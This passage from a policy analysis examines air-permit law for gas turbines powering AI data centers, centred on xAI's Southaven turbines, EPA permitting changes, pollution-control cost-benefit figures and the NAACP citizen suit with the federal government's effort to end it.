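The developers later withdrew both applications. Yucca Growth Infrastructure applied instead for one plant, the YGI Microgrid, according to the state's legal notice. Nathan Blackwood attached the notice to a public comment opposing the project. The new plan still relies on natural gas. Oracle (2026), an investor in the project, told the state in July that the new design would emit smaller amounts of regulated pollutants than the "prior combustion-based design."

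### The permits for Colossus 1 and Southaven

Shelby County's 2025 permit for Colossus 1 and Mississippi's March 2026 permit for Southaven both cover permanent turbines. The table compares them with the trailers and with Project Jupiter's original plan. Tons per turbine and per megawatt-hour are calculated from the annual totals, and the Colossus 1 capacity is based on the NAACP's figure of 13 MW for that turbine model.

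| Plant | Turbines | Capacity (MW) | NOx (tons a year) | Tons per turbine | NOx (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven trailers, as the NAACP counted them | 27 | 495 | about 1,700 | 63 | 0.36 |
| Southaven permanent plant | 41 | 1,200 | 423 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Colossus 1 permanent turbines | 15 | 195 | 87 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Project Jupiter, two original microgrids | 41 | – | 499 | 12 | – |

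Splitting a plant can let a developer avoid major source review. The permanent Southaven plant went through that review. Project Jupiter's first plan had the same number of turbines and somewhat higher emissions, but each half of the plant would have avoided it.

The Colossus 1 permit limits NOx to 87 tons a year, well under the 250-ton threshold for a major source, but it still requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and sets a 2 ppm limit. A plant can therefore face strict controls without being a major source. SCR also keeps the Colossus 1 plant out of the major category, since the same turbines would emit about ten times as much without it. At Southaven, even with SCR, the company would have had to run the 41 turbines at about 60 percent of their permitted output to stay under 250 tons.

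The Mississippi permit adds continuous NOx monitoring and limits on escaping ammonia, and it sets limits for each of three turbine models. Gauld and colleagues report that the annual limits range from 5.6 to 15.5 tons per turbine and include startup and shutdown, which the hourly limits exclude. Together, the annual limits are about 11 percent lower than what the turbines would emit if they ran at their hourly limits all year. The operator therefore has to keep emissions somewhat below the hourly limits or run the plant less than full time.

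Per megawatt-hour, both permits limit the turbines to between an eighth and a tenth of the emission rate the NAACP estimated for the trailers. Mississippi had treated the trailers as exempt, so no permit limited their emissions. At Southaven, having a permit mattered much more than whether it was major or minor.

### The case for faster permits

Major permits often take a year or more because they require modeling, a technology analysis and a public process, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). Delay is expensive for AI developers, and EPA argues that much of it protects nobody because the rules delay work on parts of a project that emit nothing.

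Faster permitting could also help the environment. If a clean permanent plant needs a year of review and a trailer-mounted generator needs none, the delay pushes developers toward trailers.

Southaven supports this argument only in part. MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's permit after construction began on the trailer site in August 2025, and the state approved it in March 2026, so the review took less than eight months. The NAACP quotes emails between EPA and state officials about a "rush to get this permit finalized." Supply problems then delayed the permanent turbines, so a faster permit would not have replaced the trailers much sooner, though it might at a site where the equipment was ready.

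### What a company may build before its permit arrives

EPA has concentrated on the rule that a company may not "begin actual construction" of a major source without a permit. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), the agency's proposal to change this rule, traces it to two memos from 1978. Under those memos, companies could plan, order equipment, clear and grade land, and store materials, but they could not pour foundations, pave, lay underground pipes or put up permanent storage buildings. In 1986 EPA extended the ban to anything needed to accommodate an emitting unit. It later applied the ban to a retaining wall, and in 1995 it refused to let companies in cold states pour footings early, before the ground froze.

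EPA was this strict because building early could give companies leverage. In 1978 it worried that a permit for a half-finished plant would be hard to refuse and that the agency might end up with a "white elephant." In 1996 it warned that companies could weaken regulators, and the public's ability to challenge a permit, by putting "equity in the ground" before getting a permit.

EPA began to change course in a 2020 draft memo that it never finalized. In September 2025 it told Maricopa County, Arizona, that the county could let the chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before issuing the air permit. TSMC could not install emitting equipment or the foundations and underground pipes for it, and it would build at its own risk because the county could still refuse the permit. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* advised clients that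 this approach could take months off a data center project.

The May 2026 proposal would add a similar approach to the nationwide rules. Companies could build the parts of a facility that do not emit pollution, such as utility lines, concrete pads and some buildings, before getting a major source permit. EPA said the change is meant to help data centers and power generation, among others, and would still ensure the highest protection for health. Emission limits would stay the same.

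The 2025 letter excluded foundations for emitting equipment from early construction, while the proposal lists concrete pads among the things a company could build early. If turbine pads qualify, the developer of an on-site power plant could prepare the site before the permit is issued and then only need to install the turbines.

The old worry about leverage applies more to AI than to most industries. When a county official decides on a power plant's permit, a finished data center might already stand next door, filled with billions of dollars' worth of chips that cannot run without the plant. The company would formally bear the risk of a refusal, but the official would be under intense pressure to approve the permit.

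The proposal also faces a legal test. The Act forbids constructing a major source without a permit but never defines "constructed." For decades courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. EPA would therefore have to persuade judges that its new reading is the best one, even though it has defended a stricter one for more than forty years.

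EPA took comments until June 29, 2026, and had planned to finish the rule by September. In mid-October, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) still distinguished guidance already in effect from rule changes that were only proposed. No final rule had appeared by early December.

### Changes to monitoring and public notice

Guidance updated in May 2026 lets EPA review a draft operating permit while the public is still commenting on it, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). This saves time, but EPA may finish its review before it sees what residents found.

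In July 2026 EPA issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid. The program requires large power plants to measure their emissions continuously and report them to EPA, which publishes hourly data. Researchers used such data to rule out the TVA plant as the cause of the pollution at Southaven. An off-grid plant may still have monitors under its own permit, but neighbors could find the readings harder to get.

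The most contested proposal concerns minor permits. Federal rules now require regulators to announce these permits and take comments for 30 days before approving them. On July 7, 2026, EPA proposed to drop that requirement for some minor sources and let each state decide. EPA says the change would empower states, while environmental groups say it would silence communities (Chemnick 2026, *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits*). The agency had received more than 4,200 comments by August 21 and had not finalized the rule by October 6 (Jones 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*).

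This proposal could affect large plants, because a plant of several hundred megawatts can qualify as minor with a synthetic minor permit. West Virginia's own rules required Fundamental Data to announce its application in a local newspaper, so residents there would still get that notice unless the state changed those rules. In a state without such a rule, neighbors might first learn of a plant like Ridgeline when construction began.

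## The dispute over temporary turbines

An air permit covers a particular place, so a power plant needs one only if the law treats the plant as fixed there. In July 2025 Mississippi accepted xAI's view that the trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven were mobile and temporary, and the company ran them without a permit.

A short stay at a site does not by itself make a machine mobile. "Mobile" refers to the kind of machine, such as a truck or portable generator. Once a model meets its emission standard, the buyer can use it in many places without getting a permit for each. A "temporary" source is one that its owner plans to remove from a site after a limited time, and it can be stationary while it is there.

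The mobile label matters more for turbines than for other engines because EPA has emission standards for portable diesel generators but none for portable turbines as mobile sources. Calling a turbine mobile therefore exempted it from the permit without requiring it to meet an equipment standard instead. MDEQ, the state's environmental agency, asked the company to reduce NOx and fine particles with whatever controls were available for portable turbines, but set no limit on either.

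### The federal definition and its twelve-month rule

Mississippi's permit rules exempt mobile sources without defining them. Under EPA's regulations, a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines are not vehicles, so the company's case depends on whether they count as nonroad engines.

A nonroad engine is an internal combustion engine that works in a moving machine, such as a bulldozer, or that people can move from place to place. Wheels, skids, handles and trailers all count as signs that an engine is portable. Two exclusions narrow the definition:

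- A portable engine no longer qualifies if it stays, or will stay, at one location for more than twelve consecutive months. If another engine replaces it and does the same job, the two stays count together.
- An engine does not qualify if it is already subject to a federal performance standard for stationary equipment.

Congress gave EPA authority over nonroad engines in 1990. A contractor may move a compressor among a dozen building sites in a year, and a permit for each site would be impractical, so regulators control the engine at the factory. The twelve-month limit keeps an owner from avoiding a permit by putting a permanent generator on wheels. Replacements count toward the same twelve months, so the owner cannot avoid the limit by swapping in a new generator every eleven months.

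### The argument for an exemption

The company argues that the turbines are mobile because they sit on trailers, and temporary because each will leave within twelve months. It also says that the state agency in charge of air permits agreed in writing, and that the company then relied on that answer.

The trailers help the company because the federal definition lists a trailer as a sign of portability. The NAACP replied in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the turbines fall under the exclusion for equipment with a federal performance standard. EPA's standard covers turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW, and every Southaven unit is far larger. The standard covers only stationary turbines, but EPA counts a turbine as stationary if it does not move while operating, even if it is mounted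 on a vehicle for portability.

The NAACP also stressed the turbines' size. The smallest model weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is nearly 100 feet long, which Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* compares to two semitrailers end to end. Size is the weaker argument because the federal definition of a nonroad engine has no size limit.

The company's point about short stays has less support in the rules. MDEQ explained, according to DeSoto County News, that federal requirements for mobile turbines did not apply to temporary ones, which then meant units running for less than a year. According to the NAACP, neither xAI's letter to the agency nor the agency's reply cited any legal authority for a temporary exemption. Mississippi's own rules also allow the state's Permit Board to issue one permit covering several locations for facilities that will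 stay at a site only briefly, which would be unnecessary if such facilities needed no permit.

The company's stated plan to remove the turbines was also hard to enforce. The NAACP argued that exempting a power plant based on its developer's intentions would replace the permit program with "a pinky swear." It pointed to the concrete pads, exhaust stacks, 17 transformers, and gas and water lines at the site as signs that the plant was meant to last. Even a temporary plant would need most of that equipment, so it is better evidence that the company had built a power plant than that the individual trailers would remain.

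State approval is a more serious argument. Companies normally ask the state whether they need a permit. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (April 2026) argued that the state's decision complicated the claim of a violation and might defeat it. A citizen suit needs a specific legal requirement to enforce, and on this view there was none.

The NAACP replied that MDEQ's letter could not change the law. Mississippi's permit rules are part of its State Implementation Plan for the Clean Air Act. Once EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it, and the state needs EPA's approval to change it, so the letter could only interpret the plan.

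The company's best argument about fairness is that it relied on the regulator's written answer, which it received four days after asking on July 25, 2025. Green Building Law Update called the use of such turbines a common practice that regulators tolerated and argued that EPA should settle the question with a new rule, not leave it to lawsuits over past conduct. But the article also relied on what it described as longstanding EPA guidance on temporary sources. In January 2026, EPA wrote that it had historically treated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources, as the NAACP noted at the time.

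The company's reliance also became harder to defend as the fleet grew. By mid-February, EPA had published that statement and the NAACP had given notice that it would sue. According to the state's roster, 42 of the 69 turbines arrived after that, including 32 after the NAACP filed suit on April 14. In its May brief, the NAACP estimated that just 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of NOx a year. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its latest reported year, though that figure is for actual emissions and the turbines' is for potential emissions.

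### The ruling of October 30, 2026

xAI asked the federal court in northern Mississippi to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they have a legal case. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss it and ruled that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). SIP is short for State Implementation Plan.

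Brown's ruling bears on the reliance argument because she found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that the court was not bound by it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She looked instead to the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, under which the plant is not a mobile source. Her reasoning could therefore apply in other states that use the same federal definitions, although other judges do not have to follow it and an appeals court could disagree.

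Brown did not decide whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act, whether to order the turbines shut down, or what penalty, if any, the company should pay. xAI can still raise other defenses, but it seems to have little left to dispute about the basic facts, since the state's own order describes the turbines as operating "without separate construction or operating permits." The state's letter could still help xAI with the penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider good-faith efforts to comply when setting one.

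As of late November, the ruling was the latest step listed on *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the case page of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. The federal government, which wants the case stopped, had also asked an appeals court to pause it.

### Mississippi's agreed order

Three months before the ruling, the state had confirmed its view in the agreed order with MZX Tech. Both sides agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules and would not in future if the company met the order's conditions. MZX had to remove each turbine by its deadline, keep its pollution controls running and report removals every two weeks. It also agreed to add no trailers after July 15, the day the last two arrived.

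Under the order, a turbine that breaks one of these conditions immediately stops being a mobile source and needs a permit. The classification therefore depends on compliance as well as on the machine itself, so a turbine on a trailer could become a stationary source without being moved.

The state also dropped the twelve-month limit for 13 of the cleanest units. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that some could run up to five months past their original deadline. The three that arrived first, on August 1, 2025, could therefore stay for 17 months. Under the federal definition, they would stop counting as nonroad engines after twelve months, even if the rest of the company's argument were right.

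The extension made sense because all 13 units have SCR and can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. If the company had removed them on time, it might have run dirtier turbines harder. But the extension ends on December 31, 2026, before most of the dirtier units have to leave. According to the July roster, 42 trailers with a total capacity of 1,200 MW would remain in January, none with SCR. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the fleet authorized in January would emit about 16 percent more NOx per unit of electricity than the fleet authorized in December.

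The order requires emissions tests only on the 14 turbines with SCR. The other 55 have the most uncertain emissions and produce nearly all of the NOx. The state amended the order on September 11, but it still does not cap the fleet's total emissions or require the company to run its cleanest turbines first. Qiang and colleagues estimate that running the cleanest turbines first would reduce deaths by 20 to 34 percent without any new equipment.

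After the 11 removals in August, the July schedule leaves 58 trailers authorized in early December 2026. Most must be removed by mid-July 2027 even if the court does not act, so the state's schedule may end the use of these turbines before the lawsuit does.

### The federal turbine standards

EPA's new source performance standards limit emissions from new equipment of a given type, wherever it operates. The agency updated the standards for turbines in January 2026. Large turbines that run most of the time face NOx limits below 10 parts per million (ppm), which generally require SCR, according to Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. Eligible turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months may emit up to 25 ppm.

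EPA created the temporary category partly because commenters argued that SCR's complexity would defeat the purpose of bringing in turbines quickly. Time used by a replacement turbine doing the same job counts toward the same 24-month limit, so an operator cannot restart the period by swapping turbines.

The new limit of 25 ppm is about 12 times the 2 ppm allowed at Southaven's permanent plant. At that plant's efficiency, 25 ppm is roughly 0.5 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, close to the 0.46 kg that Qiang and colleagues estimated for the trailers without SCR. Those trailers would therefore roughly meet the new standard if their water injection works as designed. If the much higher satellite estimate of their emissions is right, they emit closer to 90 ppm.

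A plant large enough to be a major source still needs a permit even if its turbines qualify as temporary, and that permit can set a much stricter limit than 25 ppm. The temporary category also weakens the argument that the trailers are mobile, because EPA placed temporary turbines within a rule for stationary ones.

EPA also created an exclusion from the stationary rules for portable turbines certified to nonroad engine emission standards. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the exclusion takes effect only if EPA adopts such standards. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* explains that certified turbines could then avoid federal permit review and the requirement to use the best available controls. The NAACP's argument that a performance standard already covers the turbines would no longer apply to certified units. Trailers that EPA has not certified,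 including those now at Southaven, would not qualify for the exclusion.

A proposed rule for nonroad turbines entered White House review in October 2026. EPA normally publishes a proposal after that review and then takes public comments, so in early December a final rule was probably many months away. The most important detail will be the emission limit. At 25 ppm, the rule would remove the permit requirement but leave most of the pollution, whereas a limit near 2 ppm would require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) or something as effective. Federal law stops most states from setting their own emission standards for nonroad engines, although they can still restrict where and when people use them.

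### Why a short stay makes SCR look too expensive

SCR is expensive to install, and its benefits build up over years as people breathe less pollution. Regulators who count only the benefits at one site may therefore reject equipment that would be worth buying over the turbine's whole life. Qiang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the cost of SCR on new turbines with the value of the lives it would save.

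As a simplified example, suppose SCR costs $100 to install and $5 a year to run, and prevents $20 of harm a year across all states. About 18 percent of that benefit, or $3.60 a year, goes to Mississippi. The example uses the study's 7 percent discount rate, so $20 of harm prevented ten years from now is worth about $10 today. The dollar amounts are made up, but the resulting ratios closely match the study's published ones.

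| Years in use | Harm prevented, all states | Harm prevented, Mississippi | Total cost | Benefit per $1 of cost, all states | Benefit per $1 of cost, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19 | $3 | $105 | $0.18 | $0.03 |
| 2 | $36 | $7 | $109 | $0.33 | $0.06 |
| 10 | $140 | $25 | $135 | $1.04 | $0.19 |
| 30 | $248 | $45 | $162 | $1.53 | $0.28 |

The study found that the benefits of SCR on a new turbine exceed its cost after about 9 to 10 years and reach 1.49 to 1.62 times its cost over 30 years. The benefits are less than the cost over both the twelve months Mississippi allowed and the 24 months in the federal standard. The benefits to Mississippi alone never exceed the cost. In the study's example, SCR prevents $3.60 of harm in the state each year but costs $5 a year to run.

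Qiang and colleagues' result holds under several different assumptions. Including the ammonia that SCR releases lowers the 30-year ratio to between 1.20 and 1.47. Including the benefits of less ozone raises it to between 1.81 and 1.98, and using a newer, higher estimate of the risk from fine particles raises it to about 3. Even with that higher estimate, the benefits of SCR do not exceed its costs within one or two years.

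The result is more sensitive to where the turbine goes. Among the other on-site plants, the lowest harm per ton of NOx is 55 percent of the harm at Southaven. At that plant, the 30-year ratio would fall to between 0.8 and 0.9, so the benefits of SCR would be slightly less than its cost unless ozone or the newer risk estimate is included. SCR would also prevent less harm on a turbine that spends years in storage than on one that runs constantly.

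The emission rate matters even more. The study assumes the lower, engineering estimate of what the turbines emit. If turbines without SCR emit nearly four times as much, as the satellite estimate implies, SCR would prevent about $75 of harm a year in the example and pay for itself in around a year and a half, passing even the 24-month test. Emissions tests on the trailers without SCR would help settle whether SCR is worth requiring for short stays, but the state's order does not require them.

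Adding SCR to a turbine already in service is harder to justify than installing it from the start, which takes about 20 percent less capital. The harm prevented takes 12 to 14 years to match the cost of a retrofit. For the 29 Southaven units that Qiang and colleagues evaluated, the harm prevented during the rest of their stay would be worth less than 8 percent of that cost. If the same calculation is repeated at each new site, a turbine can spend its whole working life without SCR.

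Turbines last much longer than a single deployment. The company that leases the Southaven trailers depreciates its turbines over 25 years, and its contract to power this data center runs for an initial seven years. Its two most recent contracts with other data centers have ten-year base terms, and one could be extended to 18 years.

In 2017 South Australia's government built an emergency power plant from nine turbines of a type also used at Southaven. By 2022 private operators had moved them to two other power stations, where they run under 25-year leases. In California, two turbines of this type began operating temporarily at a power plant under a 2021 emergency order and stayed. In 2026 the state brought them under the plant's regular license, which requires SCR and limits NOx to 2.5 ppm in normal operation.

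### Should the standard follow the turbine?

Qiang and colleagues propose that mobile turbines meet the emission level achievable with SCR wherever they operate. Regulators would count the benefits over the equipment's whole life and in every state, which would correct both errors in the short-stay test. The manufacturer or first owner would know what controls to install before the turbine went into service. A company also could not get looser emission limits by moving its trailers across a state line.

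The strongest objection to a strict standard is that people sometimes need power quickly. After a hurricane or the sudden failure of a power station, a hospital may care much more about getting electricity this week than about NOx. SCR adds a catalyst, ammonia deliveries and more equipment to set up, and a strict standard could make existing turbines unavailable until their owners retrofitted them, burdening people who had no time to plan.

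Southaven shows that SCR need not slow a deployment much. Seven of the first eight trailers there had it, and three of those arrived within days of the state's letter. But all seven were the smallest model in the fleet, and none of the 42 trailers that arrived from late March onward had SCR. It is unclear whether that was because of cost, a shortage of such units or the need for larger machines, so the evidence that a whole gigawatt could arrive as quickly with SCR is weaker.

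An exception for declared emergencies would address much of the objection. Unlike a hospital after a storm, data center developers waiting for a grid connection know months ahead how much power they will need. The exception would have to be short, though, since the turbines in South Australia and California outlasted the emergencies they were brought in for. Qiang and colleagues suggest allowing a longer stay only if a turbine meets the permanent plant's limits, much as Mississippi did with the 13 trailers. Owners would then have a reason to buy SCR at the start.

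An equipment standard limits how much each turbine pollutes, but not how many turbines a company puts in one place. If all 69 Southaven trailers had met the permanent plant's 2 ppm limit and run at full power all year, they would still have emitted about 690 tons of NOx. That is nearly three times the major-source threshold, so a plant of that size would warrant a review of its effect on local air and a chance for neighbors to comment.

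## What the law lets affected communities do

Neighbors of a power plant that runs without a required air permit can sue the operator in federal court, and the court can order the plant to stop. If most of the neighbors are Black or poor, the pollution may also burden them more than it burdens other people. US law treats that unequal burden as a separate wrong and gives them much less recourse against it. They usually have to prove that somebody intended it or ask a government agency to act for them.

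The NAACP's lawsuit over the Southaven turbines alleges violations of the Clean Air Act, not discrimination, although its complaint says that Black people make up a much larger share of the population around the plant than they do nationally.

### How a citizen suit works

Congress included a citizen suit provision in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and in most major environmental laws that followed. Private parties can sue a company that exceeds an emission limit or builds without a required permit. They can also sue EPA for failing to do something the Act requires.

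Before suing over an emission limit, a group must write to the company, the state and EPA and then wait 60 days. During that time, the company can comply and officials can bring their own case. If EPA or the state sues and pursues the case diligently, the private suit cannot go ahead. The NAACP sent its notice letter on February 13, 2026, and filed its complaint on April 14, the sixtieth day. According to the state's roster, ten more trailers reached Southaven between those dates.

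To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must show a harm that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. An organization can rely on harm to its members, and the members need not be ill. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about mercury in a South Carolina river, the Supreme Court accepted that people were harmed if reasonable worry about pollution made them stop using the river. The NAACP complaint therefore describes daily life in detail. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs to sleep. A couple who live five and a half miles away use their gazebo less and host relatives less often. Because standing depends on who is harmed, people in Tennessee can sue over smokestacks in Mississippi.

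**Penalties.** A court can fine the company up to $124,426 a day for each violation, though judges rarely impose the maximum. The money goes to the US Treasury, apart from up to $100,000 that the judge may direct to local health or environmental projects. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a full year is about $45 million. If a judge counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what a 1 GW data center earns by Cleanview's estimate.

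**Injunction.** A court can also order the company to stop until it has a permit, which threatens a data center developer in a hurry much more than a fine does. A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair, and that the order would be fair to both sides and serve the public.

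A citizen suit can force a company to get a permit and install the pollution controls the permit requires, but not to move the plant. Southaven's permitted turbines are going up on the same site as the trailer-mounted ones.

### NAACP v. X.AI

On May 6, 2026, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction against the trailers. Judge Debra M. Brown gave xAI until June 15 to respond and scheduled an evidentiary hearing for August 24.

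On June 15, xAI asked her to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. The same day, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have the whole suit dismissed so that the NAACP could not file it again. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the request. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to demand that the suit be dismissed.

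The NAACP replied that the Act lets EPA's administrator, not the Justice Department, join a citizen suit. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, then backed the motion, as E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* reported in July.

By September, Judge Brown had not ruled on the government's request. On September 18 the government argued to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, that the delay amounted to a refusal, and asked it to pause the case. The Fifth Circuit declined because Brown had not yet ruled.

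On October 19, the judge let EPA's administrator join the case but held that joining did not include the power to end it. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), she found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation of the Clean Air Act" that would give the government that power. She also held that the September appeal was premature and gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

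The government filed a claim against the NAACP on the day of the deadline, asking the court to declare that a citizen suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). Headlines such as Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) were accurate, but the government had to file something that week to stay in the case. The claim repeats an argument that Brown had rejected four days earlier, and it may mainly serve to preserve the question for an appeal.

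On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion, so the case can go forward. She had apparently not decided on the injunction by early December, seven months after the NAACP requested it. Her ruling should help that request, since she decided the main legal dispute, the turbines' status, in the NAACP's favor.

There is little left to decide in the September appeal now that Brown has ruled on the question. The government can challenge her October 19 order instead, but unless an exception applies, a party must wait until a case ends to appeal a refusal to dismiss it. No Fifth Circuit decision on the government's power to end the suit had appeared by early December.

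The delay matters because the trailers are due to leave by mid-July 2027, and an injunction issued after that would stop nothing. The claim for penalties could survive, because Congress changed the Act in 1990 to allow suits over repeated past violations. The plaintiffs' estimate of the plant's potential NOx emissions rose from about 1,700 tons a year in the April complaint to more than 5,000 in October.

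### Whether the government can end a private suit

The government's statutory argument starts with its right under the Act to join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time." Someone who joins as a plaintiff has a plaintiff's rights, and federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The government says it can therefore drop this case for everyone. It adds that Congress meant citizen suits to fill gaps in public enforcement. In *Gwaltney* (1987), a Clean Water Act case, the Supreme Court warned against private plaintiffs seeking penalties that EPA had decided to give up.

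In *Gwaltney*, the Court gave the example of the EPA finding a violator, ordering it to comply, and waiving penalties in exchange. At Southaven, the federal government has issued no order. In its memorandum, it argues that it may choose not to enforce the law and that its choice should bind everyone else. It does not argue that the turbines were legal without permits.

The text of the Act also counts against the government. Congress specified that a citizen suit is blocked when the government has "commenced and is diligently prosecuting" its own case, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. An unwritten power to end suits by objecting would make that condition nearly pointless, because an administration could stop a suit it disliked without prosecuting anything.

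The constitutional argument is more serious. Article II gives the executive power to the president, and the government says that power includes deciding when not to punish a violation. A fine paid to the Treasury punishes a wrong against the public, so on this view a private group that seeks one is doing the president's job. Justice Scalia took this position in his *Laidlaw* dissent, calling such a plaintiff "a self-appointed mini-EPA." The government does accept private suits under antitrust and employment discrimination law, where the plaintiff recovers lost money or wages.

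The two sides mainly disagree about whose interest a fine serves. The majority in *Laidlaw* held that a fine can protect the people who sue, even though they receive none of it, because it deters the company from polluting again. Brown followed that reasoning. According to Stan, she wrote that plaintiffs who sue in their own name over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power." The NAACP had also argued that private suits of this kind have roots in the common law, according to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026).

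Both sides can cite the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue contractors who defraud the government. That law also lets the government dismiss such a suit over the plaintiff's objection. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* explains that the Justice Department wants a similar power over Clean Air Act suits, but Congress did not write one into that act. Fraud plaintiffs also sue over the government's losses, while the nurse in Southaven is suing over the air she breathes.

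The government's case is weakest on the injunction. An order to stop polluting someone's air is personal relief, much like the relief the government accepts under other laws. The department argues that its objection to the fines lets it dismiss the entire case, but a court that shared that objection could strike the fines and let the rest proceed.

Brown's ruling could be overturned on appeal. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit considered a citizen suit against ExxonMobil, and eight of its judges joined a dissent that raised the Article II concern. Seven others rejected the concern, but one of their three reasons was that the government supported that suit, and it opposes this one. If the government won on appeal, the administration in office would decide whether a company it favors faces enforcement. Tom Mariani, a former head of environmental enforcement at the Justice Department, told E&E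 News that such a win would be a "pretty sweeping change."

EPA could try to protect xAI more conventionally by formally deciding that the turbines need no permit. But that decision could be challenged in court, as Greenberg Traurig notes, and EPA would have to explain why it had historically treated portable turbines as stationary.

### The national-security argument

The government's factual case relies largely on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wrote that Grok is one of only three AI models suitable for critical work on the military's secret and top-secret networks, and that it helped US forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in an operation called Epic Fury. He warned that limits on energy or reserve computing would severely affect many military tools. On October 12, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the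 military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

The government's legal theory depends little on national security. The department told the court that judges cannot review its reasons for ending the suit. If that is right, it could also end a suit against a paint factory, even with no military interest at stake.

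Security could matter more to the injunction, because a judge deciding whether to grant one must weigh the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training to protect whales. The Supreme Court lifted those limits, deferring heavily to naval officers about what the training required. xAI can make a similar argument, but it is a private company with many customers, including Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from it. A judge could therefore ask why a power shortage would have to affect the military's work first. The judge could also order a partial shutdown, starting with the turbines that lack SCR.

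Congress included narrow exceptions for security emergencies in the Act. For example, the president may exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde for up to two years at a time if the necessary controls are not available and national security requires it. That exemption would not excuse a missing NOx permit.

### Why discrimination is harder to prove

In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court held that an unequal effect is not enough to show a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Plaintiffs must prove that officials acted at least partly because of race. Two years later, a federal judge in Houston refused to stop a landfill in a mostly Black neighborhood because the plaintiffs lacked such proof, although she thought the decision to allow it was insensitive. Robert Bullard's count of the city's landfills began as research for that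 case.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 looks more promising. It forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, which includes nearly every state environmental agency. The statute itself covers only intentional discrimination, but EPA and other agencies wrote rules that also barred recipients from running programs with a discriminatory effect, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under those rules, a community that could not prove intent could instead show that a state's permits kept putting pollution in the same neighborhoods.

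For a few days in 2001, this approach worked in court. A cement company wanted to open a plant to grind slag, a waste product of steelmaking, in Waterfront South, a Camden, New Jersey, neighborhood where 91 percent of residents were people of color. The state approved the plant because its particle emissions would not push the air over the federal limit. On April 19 a federal judge blocked it, ruling that the state should also have considered the area's existing pollution, its residents' poor health and the race of the people affected.

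Five days later, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that private parties cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The Camden judge tried to keep his order in place under another civil rights law, but an appeals court reversed him in December, and the plant opened.

After *Sandoval*, communities could still complain to EPA, which can investigate a state agency and ultimately cut off its funding. In 2016 the US Commission on Civil Rights reported that EPA had never cut off funding for this reason.

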